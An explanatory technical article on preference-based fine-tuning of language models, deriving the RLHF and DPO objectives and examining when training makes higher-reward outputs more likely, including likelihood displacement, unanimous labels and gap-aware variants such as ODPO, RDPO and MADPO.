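# Does preference-based fine-tuning make higher-reward outputs more likely, and how smooth must the reward be?

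## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what would count as success?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model using comparisons between outputs. A person, or a second model acting as judge, picks the better of two outputs for the same request, and training shifts the model according to many thousands of these choices. Developers use it mainly on language models, but also on image and video generators, as *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) records. Its appeal is that people can often recognise a quality that they could not write down. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks how to hack into a computer system. The considerations behind a good reply are hard to encode in examples for the model to imitate, but most people could say which of two replies they would prefer the model to give.

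People commonly expect a model trained this way to produce better outputs more often. For that to happen, a difference in quality has to produce a label, the label has to change the model's parameters, and the change has to make good outputs more likely, including outputs that nobody compared. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

### Prompts, outputs and pairs

A language model takes a prompt x and produces an output y one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of the whole output, π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). This product is tiny for an output of several hundred tokens, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-probability. Halving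 any probability lowers its log-probability by 0.69.

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over all possible outputs for a prompt. Its probabilities for a given prompt add up to one, so lowering the probability of one output must raise the probability of at least one other. Fine-tuning starts from the reference model π_ref, a fixed copy of the model against which researchers measure all change. The reference model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good example outputs.

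Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, a chosen output y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected output y_l. "Chosen" means only that the output was preferred to the rejected one. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe one set of pairs in *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a family of open models from Switzerland. They drew answers from 24 models with between 0.5 billion and 675 billion parameters. Another model scored the answers from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt became the pair. The model being trained might never write either answer.

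### From a reward to a label, and back to a reward

The theory assumes that a true reward r*(x, y) stands behind the labels, a score for each output that nobody observes. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the score to the label:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

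The probability that a rater prefers one output to another is the sigmoid, σ, of the reward gap between them. With a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to prefer either output. With a gap of 1, the rater prefers the higher-reward output 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95% of the time. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to the reward of every output for a prompt would not change these probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good.

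Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model in two stages, which follow SFT. In the first, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. It assigns each output a score r_φ(x, y), and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the label the raters actually chose. What comes out is a learned reward, and it can be wrong. In the second stage the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

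$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average learned reward of outputs sampled from the policy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of the ratio of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The coefficient beta (β) sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was trained on, and without it the policy could end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

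The classic procedure takes a lot of memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps four models in memory at once, while the method Rafailov and colleagues proposed to replace it keeps two.

### Direct preference optimisation

That method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution on paper, at which the reward of an output equals β times the log of its policy-to-reference probability ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences within a prompt, so the extra term cancels. One can then put the log-ratios where the reward model's scores used to stand and train the policy on the pairs directly:

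$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction in the formula is the factor by which an output's probability has changed since training began. The logarithm of that factor, times β, is the output's implicit reward, which is zero at the start, positive for outputs that have gained probability and negative for outputs that have lost it. The implicit margin is the implicit reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one. The sigmoid turns the margin into a Bradley–Terry probability for the observed label, and the negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, which is larger when the probability is lower. The loss on a pair is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.05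 at a margin of 3. The expectation averages the loss over the data.

Beta plays the same role as in RLHF, though less visibly. With β = 1, the chosen-to-rejected probability ratio must grow by a factor of 2.7 to reach a margin of 1. With β = 0.1, the value Xu and colleagues used for the online part of their training, it must grow by a factor of about 22,000 to reach the same margin. A small β therefore lets the policy change a lot before the loss flattens out.

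One training step on a single pair moves the parameters in the direction that would raise the log-probability of the chosen output and lower that of the rejected one, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) reports that every margin is zero at the start, so every pair has the same sigmoid weight of one half, and that pairs get progressively less weight as the policy separates them more widely.

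DPO-style training is currently used as a late step in building open models. Xu and colleagues applied it after SFT and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. For their 8-billion-parameter model, they used an online form, in which the model being trained writes the outputs to be compared. For their 70-billion-parameter model, they used a fixed collection first and then the online form. The order of DPO and reinforcement learning is not settled, since *Olmo 3* (2025) describes another open model family in which DPO comes first.

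### Four claims that sound alike

To say that such training "makes better outputs more likely" can mean at least four things.

- The margin claim: the implicit margin between the chosen and the rejected output grows.
- The ranking claim: the policy gives the chosen output at least as much probability as the rejected one.
- The likelihood claim: the chosen output's own probability rises above its value under the reference model.
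- The reward claim: the average true reward of outputs sampled from the policy rises.

It is easy to slide from one of these claims to another. Rafailov and colleagues introduce DPO with a version of the margin claim, that it raises the log-probability of preferred responses relative to dispreferred ones. They later write that the gradient "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions", which is the likelihood claim, although the loss measures only the margin.

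Training can shift probability towards the chosen output without ranking it above the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen output a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.08, and training moves them to 0.03 and 0.06. The log-ratio margin (the implicit margin before multiplication by β) rises from 0 to 0.69, but the rejected output is still twice as likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, therefore distinguish two measures. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, while ranking accuracy is the share in which the policy makes the chosen output at least as likely as the rejected one. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because users receive samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

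Chen and colleagues also prove that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, a DPO loss of 0.6 or less on that pair guarantees that the trained policy does too. A loss below 0.69 means the margin is positive, so the policy's chosen-to-rejected probability ratio is higher than the reference model's, which was already at least one. This guarantee doesn't hold when the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. According to *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), DPO then in effect aims at a negative target, so a policy can reach a low loss with the rejected output still more likely than the chosen one. Length also affects the ranking, because each additional token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one. Chosen outputs tend to be longer, so a policy can score badly on ranking for reasons that have little to do with quality.

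The gap between the margin claim and the likelihood claim is wider, and simple numbers show it.

| | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen output | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rejected output | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| All other outputs together | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The log-ratio is log(0.05/0.10) = −0.69 for the chosen output and log(0.01/0.10) = −2.30 for the rejected one, so the log-ratio margin has grown from 0 to 1.61. With β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.18. The two outputs were equally likely before training, and the chosen one is now five times as likely as the rejected one. Training has worked by every measure that compares the two outputs with each other, even though the chosen output is half as likely as before.

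This can happen because the loss depends on the two probabilities only through their ratio. Multiplying both by the same factor, however small, leaves the margin unchanged. More generally, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that DPO optimises a relative margin and does not directly constrain the absolute likelihoods or how probability spreads over the remaining outputs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can lower the loss regardless of the chosen output's final probability.

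The same pattern has appeared in a real training run. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a run in which GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model, trained on 100 pairs from a public dialogue dataset. Between the first epoch and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the chosen outputs fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap widened from 11.7 to 128.6. A fall in the probability of the chosen outputs is known as likelihood displacement. A thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice, and the run doesn't show how common likelihood displacement is in ordinary training.

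### Where the reward goes

Neither the table nor the preference pair shows whether the average true reward rose in the numerical example, because that depends on the rewards of the other outputs, which the table groups into one row. Suppose the chosen output has a true reward of 1, the rejected one has a true reward of 0, and none of the other outputs loses probability. Training moved 0.05 of probability from the chosen output and 0.09 from the rejected one to other outputs. The policy's average reward rises if the outputs that gained this 0.14 have an average reward above about 0.36. If their average is 0.5, the policy's average reward rises by 0.02, even though the chosen output lost half its probability. If their average is 0.2, it falls by about 0.02.

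A rise in the chosen output's probability doesn't guarantee a higher average reward either. For example, its probability could rise from 0.10 to 0.15 while the rejected output's falls to 0.02, leaving 0.83 for the rest. If the average reward among the rest falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the policy's average reward falls from 0.50 to 0.48.

With real text, the other outputs matter even more than these figures suggest. A reply with a log-probability of −247 is one exact string of words that the model will in practice never produce, before or after training, so doubling or halving its probability has no noticeable effect on the average reward. Any benefit of preference training comes from other outputs that resemble the compared ones in some respect, and the hope is that the ones that gain probability also have a high reward.

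For anyone who uses the model, the reward claim is what counts as success. It is also the hardest to check, because the true reward normally can't be observed. Rafailov and colleagues could check it in one experiment because they had built the reward themselves, using a sentiment classifier to score continuations of film reviews. They plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference model over 22 training runs. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at a given divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. For summarising forum posts, they had to use a win rate instead, which is the share of cases in which a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's output to a fixed comparison text. DPO reached about 61% and PPO 57%. A win rate is a reasonable substitute, but it measures only how often the model wins, not by how much, and it depends on the judge's preferences.

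The training loss is a worse proxy for success. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) compares policies under a fixed Bradley–Terry judge and finds pairs in which the policy with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model that sends each token through only some of its parts. In a first, naive run, DPO converged, but the model was less accurate on benchmarks than the SFT checkpoint it had started from. The same recipe had caused no such drop in accuracy in a conventional model, and the developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanism that balances the load between the parts. The fault was therefore probably in the architecture's training settings rather than in DPO itself, but the developers needed the benchmarks to find it because the training run had converged.

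## What does the mathematics promise under ideal conditions?

A low training loss doesn't guarantee a better model, so it helps to know what perfect training would achieve. The RLHF objective has an exact solution for any reward, and that solution shows which outputs become more or less likely.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is the average reward of the policy's outputs minus the KL penalty:

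$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find its maximum, multiply each output's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total Z so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

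$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Now put this expression into the objective in place of r(y). The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the one policy that maximises the objective. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) lists the technical conditions: the policies and the reference model must give positive probability to the same outputs, and Z and the averages involved must be finite. An output that the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero however high its reward.

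Only the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β matters, so doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a smaller β concentrates the optimum on high-reward outputs, while a larger β keeps it close to the reference model. With no penalty, the optimum is the single-answer policy that the penalty is meant to prevent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse".

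### Beating a rival is not enough

Suppose the model can produce only three outputs and β is 1.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal probabilities.

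Between any two outputs, the odds shift towards the one with the higher reward:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

For example, B's odds against A rise from 0.6 to 1.63. But an output's own probability rises only if exp(r(y)/β) is larger than Z, which means that its reward must exceed β log Z. Here that threshold is about 1.03. B's reward is 1, so its probability drops from 0.300 to 0.292, even though raters would choose B over A 73% of the time and the policy has learned their preferences perfectly.

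The fall is small because B is close to the threshold. If C's reward were 4 instead of 2, B's optimal probability would be only 0.067, even with A and B unchanged. A pair alone therefore can't show whether the chosen output should become more likely, because that depends on every other output the model could produce.

The threshold also depends on β and always lies between the reference model's average reward and the highest available reward, which are 0.7 and 2 here. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. B loses probability at β = 1 but would gain it at any β above about 1.09. At β = 10, the threshold is 0.73 and B's probability rises to 0.308.

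β log Z is also the highest value the objective can reach, since the KL term in the last formula for J vanishes at π*. The implicit reward of an output under the optimal policy is therefore its reward minus this maximum. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a difference an advantage, and *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) interprets DPO's implicit reward this way.

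The optimal policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference model's, and strictly higher unless all outputs have the same reward. The reference model incurs no penalty, so its score on the objective is its average reward. The optimal policy scores at least as well after its penalty is subtracted, so its average reward cannot be lower. In the example, the average rises from 0.70 to 1.35. The margin and reward claims therefore hold under ideal conditions, but the likelihood claim can fail. The ranking claim can also fail, because a small reward gap may not offset a reference model that gives the worse output a much higher probability.

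*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) shows that the implicit reward under the optimal policy, averaged over the reference model's outputs, equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π*), which can't be positive. In the example it is −0.33. Developers sometimes create the reference model by training it on the chosen outputs (SFT). Those outputs are then typical of the reference model, so their implicit rewards must be negative on average if DPO reaches the optimum. The paper's experiments fit this account. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected outputs both fell while the margin between them grew. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen outputs stayed above zero. Likelihood displacement is therefore not always a sign of failure. But the argument concerns an average at the optimum, so it can't show that the probability lost in a particular run went to better outputs.

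*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep-learning theory, also treats the margin claim as a likelihood claim. It proves a result about log-odds but describes an update as increasing the chosen output's log-likelihood.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible outputs of 100 tokens. DPO avoids the sum because β log Z is the term that depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels within a pair:

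$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Replacing π* on the right-hand side with the policy being trained, then applying the Bradley–Terry sigmoid, gives a preference probability. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

This substitution doesn't restrict the rewards that DPO can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if β and all reference probabilities are positive, any reward can be written as β times a log-ratio after subtracting a suitable constant for each prompt. The only constant that works is β log Z, which turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 in the example into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore stresses that DPO "is learning a reward model at its core".

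Minimising the loss leads to π* because it makes the implicit margin match the true reward gap. In the example of A and B, the reward gap is 1, so about 731 of 1,000 labels favour B and 269 favour A. The labels favouring B push the implicit margin up, and those favouring A push it down. The upward push weakens as the margin grows, until the downward push balances it and stops the margin at exactly 1.

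Once every margin is correct, the log-ratios of A, B and C must be c, c + 1 and c + 2 for some c. The three probabilities must add up to one, so c must be −1.03, which is −log Z. B's log-ratio is therefore −0.03, so B loses probability under DPO even though the normaliser Z cancels in each pair and does not appear in the loss.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim to prove in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* that DPO's target is not the distribution π* given in the original DPO paper. They base this on a comparison of DPO with a method that draws its pairs from the policy being trained, so the mix of pairs changes as the policy does. For a fixed mix of pairs, the argument above does lead to π*, provided that several assumptions hold.

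### What the result assumes

- Bradley–Terry preferences turn label frequencies into reward gaps. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO still share an optimum in such cases, as long as a best-fitting finite reward exists. Agreement between the two methods is therefore no evidence that either has captured what raters want. Bradley–Terry also makes the optimum independent of how often each pair is compared, an invariance that Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, call fragile because it depends on this assumption.
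- Unlimited labels make the observed frequencies equal the true preference probabilities. With only a few labels per pair, the policy fits the accidents of the sample.
- Comparisons that connect all outputs, directly or through a chain, make it possible to place every reward on one scale. If raters compare only A and B, the labels fix the ratio between those two probabilities, but C could have a probability of 0.01 or 0.90 without changing the loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar three-output example for a related loss, with infinitely many optimal policies.
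- A policy that can express any distribution lets training set each output's probability independently, apart from the requirement that they add up to one. Real models can't do this, and a limited model may be unable to represent π* at all.
- Exact optimisation means that training reaches the minimum of the loss. With a separate adjustable score for each output, the DPO loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. A neural network offers no such guarantee.

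When labels are limited, the quality of the result depends on coverage, which is how well the compared outputs include those the trained policy could come to produce. Theorists often measure coverage by the largest factor by which the policy makes something more likely than the process that collected the data did. For whole outputs, this factor can be enormous. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that the amount of data DPO needs can depend instead on the corresponding factor for individual steps, which can be exponentially smaller. The data must still cover the steps that the trained policy would take.

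### Unanimous labels push the odds to infinity

When every label for a pair favours the same output, there are no opposing labels to balance. The loss at a margin of m is then log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows without reaching a minimum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite reward gap gives a preference probability of exactly one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the ideal policy therefore gives the losing output a probability of zero, whatever β is. A large β still makes the loss flatten after a smaller change in the policy, but it no longer determines where training would eventually end.

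Their experiments show the effect in a case simple enough to meet most of the ideal assumptions. Each of three outputs had its own parameter, and each pair had one label: the first output beat the second and the third, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to the first output at every penalty strength they tried.

This can happen even when raters in general disagree. If 80% of raters would prefer one output, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one pair of replies with one label. In theory, the optimum for such a pair gives the rejected reply a probability of zero. The chosen reply can have any positive probability, and the loss doesn't constrain how the rest is divided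 among other outputs. What a real model learns from these pairs therefore depends on where training stops and how the model generalises.

In 1957, Ford worked out when the Bradley–Terry model has finite best-fitting scores. The condition can be described with arrows that run from each output to every output it has beaten at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains that finite and unique estimates exist exactly when a path of arrows leads from every output to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) adds that it isn't enough for the comparisons to connect all outputs, because an output that has never lost has no arrow pointing to it. In such cases, some estimated probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry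 model*. For a single pair, one contrary label makes the estimate finite; for example, 99 wins out of 100 give a reward gap of 4.6.

With more labels per pair, such contrary results become likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that, in every compared pair, each output wins at least once. For three outputs with reward gaps of at most 2, the bound is about 53% with 20 labels per pair and about 99% with 50.

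RLHF has the same problem in theory but is partly protected in practice. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that a separately trained reward model tends to underfit unanimous labels, so its reward gaps stay finite and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can limit the damage.

### Why smoothness plays no part yet

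The derivation does not depend on how similar two outputs are. If A and C were dosage instructions that differed by one digit, with rewards of 0 and 2, their optimal probabilities would be the same as if they were unrelated texts. Under ideal conditions, the reward can differ sharply between similar outputs because raters compare every output and training adjusts each one separately. A real model has labels for only a tiny fraction of its possible outputs and must generalise to the rest, so it matters whether similar outputs have similar rewards.

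## How much does a reward gap tell the training?

With unlimited labels for a pair of outputs, we could calculate the reward gap exactly from the share of labels favouring each one. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and how much we can learn from so few labels depends on the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model quantifies this dependence.

| True reward gap | Probability that a rater prefers the better output | Labels needed to find the right order | Labels needed to measure the gap to within 1 |
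|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | about 1,080 | about 15 |
| 1 | 0.731 | about 10 | about 20 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1 | about 85 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1 | about 580 |

Both counts assume that independent raters label the same pair, and both use 95% confidence. If p is the probability in the second column, the majority of n labels favours the better output 95% of the time once n reaches about

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\, p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

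For a gap of 0.1, this is 2.71 × 0.2494 / 0.000624, or about 1,080. For a gap of 1, the formula gives about 10, but it is an approximation, and an exact count gives 11. The last column is 1.96²/(p(1 − p)), the number of labels needed to estimate the gap with a margin of error of ±1.

Labels are weak evidence of the reward gap at both ends of the table. At a gap of 0.1, a single label is barely better than a coin toss at giving the right order. At a gap of 5, one label almost certainly gives the right order but hardly any information about the gap's size. About one label in 21 favors the lower-reward output at a gap of 3, compared with about one in 150 at a gap of 5, so telling these gaps apart takes many labels.

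### What one label leaves out

A pair with a gap of 0.1 and a pair with a gap of 5 enter the dataset in the same form. The DPO gradient doesn't distinguish them either. If m is the implicit margin, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The formula for the weight, σ(−m), does not include the true reward gap. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the policy has moved the wrong way.

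Training in several rounds doesn't make a pair's initial weight depend on its ratings. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) study Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the model writes several outputs per prompt, a stronger model rates them, and the DPO loss trains the model on pairs with clearly different ratings. Each round uses the current model as the reference model, which resets every margin to zero, so all pairs start with the same weight.

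The size of a gap can still affect training through the mix of labels across pairs. If 73% of labels favour the more polite answer, a model that generalises across the pairs would learn a margin of about 1 for politeness, even though each pair has only one label.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a general version of this result. Let π_w be the distribution of chosen outputs for a prompt and π_l the distribution of rejected ones, and assume that the dataset draws the two outputs of a pair independently. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

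$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Up to a constant, an output's implicit reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen outputs to its frequency among rejected ones. An output three times as common among chosen outputs as among rejected ones therefore has a reward 1.1 higher than an output equally common in both. The formula doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model, but it does assume that the chosen and rejected outputs in a pair are independent. This is a strong assumption, because in real data each output is labeled by comparing it with the other.

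Many datasets lack even this indirect information about the size of the gap. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the labels often come from a reward model that always marks the higher-scoring output as chosen. A gap of 0.1 then gives the same unanimous labels as a gap of 5, so pooling more pairs can't show which gap is larger.

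### Putting the size back

The most direct remedy is a fractional label. If g is the reward gap, the theoretical version of DNO minimises

$$-\sigma(g)\log\sigma(m) - \sigma(-g)\log\sigma(-m),$$

whose minimum is at m = g. This loss does what a large number of labels on the same pair would do. DNO defines an output's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy, so rewards lie between 0 and 1, and σ(g) can't exceed 0.73. The practical version rescales the rewards and uses an ordinary hard label, which treats σ(g) as 1. It keeps only pairs with a large rating difference to make that approximation less bad. But Tsai and colleagues note that a large difference on a rating scale of 0 to 6 isn't a calibrated reward gap, and that they haven't measured how good the approximation is.

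#### An offset in the loss

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, keep the hard label but subtract an offset from the margin. Their method, ODPO, minimises

$$-\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

where s is a score, f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. With α = 0 this is DPO. To derive the loss, they add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each implicit reward. The probability that the noisy reward of the chosen output exceeds that of the rejected one by more than Δ is then σ(m − Δ).

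In the main experiments, α is 1 and f is the logarithm. The logarithm of a score difference below 1 is negative, so many pairs get a negative offset, which relaxes the requirement. At the start of training, when m = 0, the gradient weight for a score difference d is σ(log d) = d/(1 + d). The weight is 0.09 for a difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. Much of the logarithmic offset's effect is therefore to reduce the weight of near-ties.

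The first test used GPT-2 Large, trained to write positive film reviews with 14 values of β and sampled twice for each trained model. The Pareto front was the set of results that no other result beat on both reward and KL divergence. ODPO produced all the points on the front with 5,000 pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all of them with 10,000. In a second test, on reducing toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods performed similarly.

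The offset relies on the scores being accurate. In these two tests they were exact, because the same reward supplied the scores and measured success. The third test, on summarising forum posts, used human ratings on a seven-point scale. In comparisons on 100 prompts, ODPO beat DPO 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time at five sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is). The standard error is about five points, so only the 62% result stands out from an even split.

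#### Ratings alongside labels

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, reach a similar loss by adding a rating to the reward in the RLHF objective. If ĝ is the rating of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, their RDPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\hat g\right),$$

where a smaller β₁ expresses more trust in the ratings. This is ODPO with α = β/β₁ and no logarithm. The ideal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β + r̂/β₁), where r̂ is the rating, so quality counts twice: once through the labels and once through the ratings. If the ratings equal the true reward and β₁ = β, the target is the same as for plain DPO with half the β. A gain over DPO at a single β could therefore come simply from a weaker hold on the reference model. Amini and colleagues' first two comparisons avoid this problem because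 they cover a range of β values.

Under ODPO and RDPO, as under DPO, a single label on a pair can still push the margin up without limit. A second loss by Viano and colleagues, ML-RDPO, removes the problem:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \frac{(\hat g - m)^2}{2V}.$$

It assumes that the rating gap is normally distributed around the true gap with variance V, and that the rating error is independent of the label. The squared term pulls the margin towards the rating gap. With a rating gap of ĝ = 1 and V = 1, the margin settles at 1.23, above the rating gap because the label also pushes it upwards. The labels and ratings need not come from the same pairs.

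In theory, ratings are useful because DPO may need much more data when reward gaps are large. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a known upper bound on DPO's error contains the factor R²e^(4R)/N under a square root, where N is the number of pairs. Keeping the bound constant while R rises from 1 to 2 takes about 218 times as many pairs. Real training may need far fewer, but the exponential arises because the logistic curve flattens and labels on large gaps look almost alike, which also explains the last column of the table above. Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove this exponential factor. They measure accuracy by the average squared error in the rating gaps on pairs drawn like those in the dataset, and their guarantees still hold with some error. In tests with three starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest average win rate against the starting model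 and ML-RDPO the second highest, ahead of DPO and a method that uses only ratings.

#### Weights that depend on the gap

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) starts from the observation that one β doesn't suit all pairs. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the earlier figures behind this observation. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and then 0.5, the win rate fell from 43% to 37% and then 33% on data with small gaps, but rose from 7% to 28% and then 31% on data with large gaps.

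Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and then multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that depends on its learned reward gap h:

$$-w(h)\log\sigma(m), \qquad w(h) = \begin{cases}\sigma(c\,h)/\sigma(h) & \text{if } h > -\tau\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$c = c_{\min} + \frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}$$

The coefficient c is above 1 for gaps smaller than the threshold τ and below 1 for larger ones, and λ sets how abruptly c changes. Suppose the labels follow the reward model's probabilities. Labels for the better output then have frequency σ(h) and weight σ(ch)/σ(h), which multiply to σ(ch). For gaps below the threshold, the same calculation gives σ(−ch) for labels favoring the worse output, so the margin settles at ch instead of h. With c = 2, the policy learns a gap of 0.5 as if it were 1.

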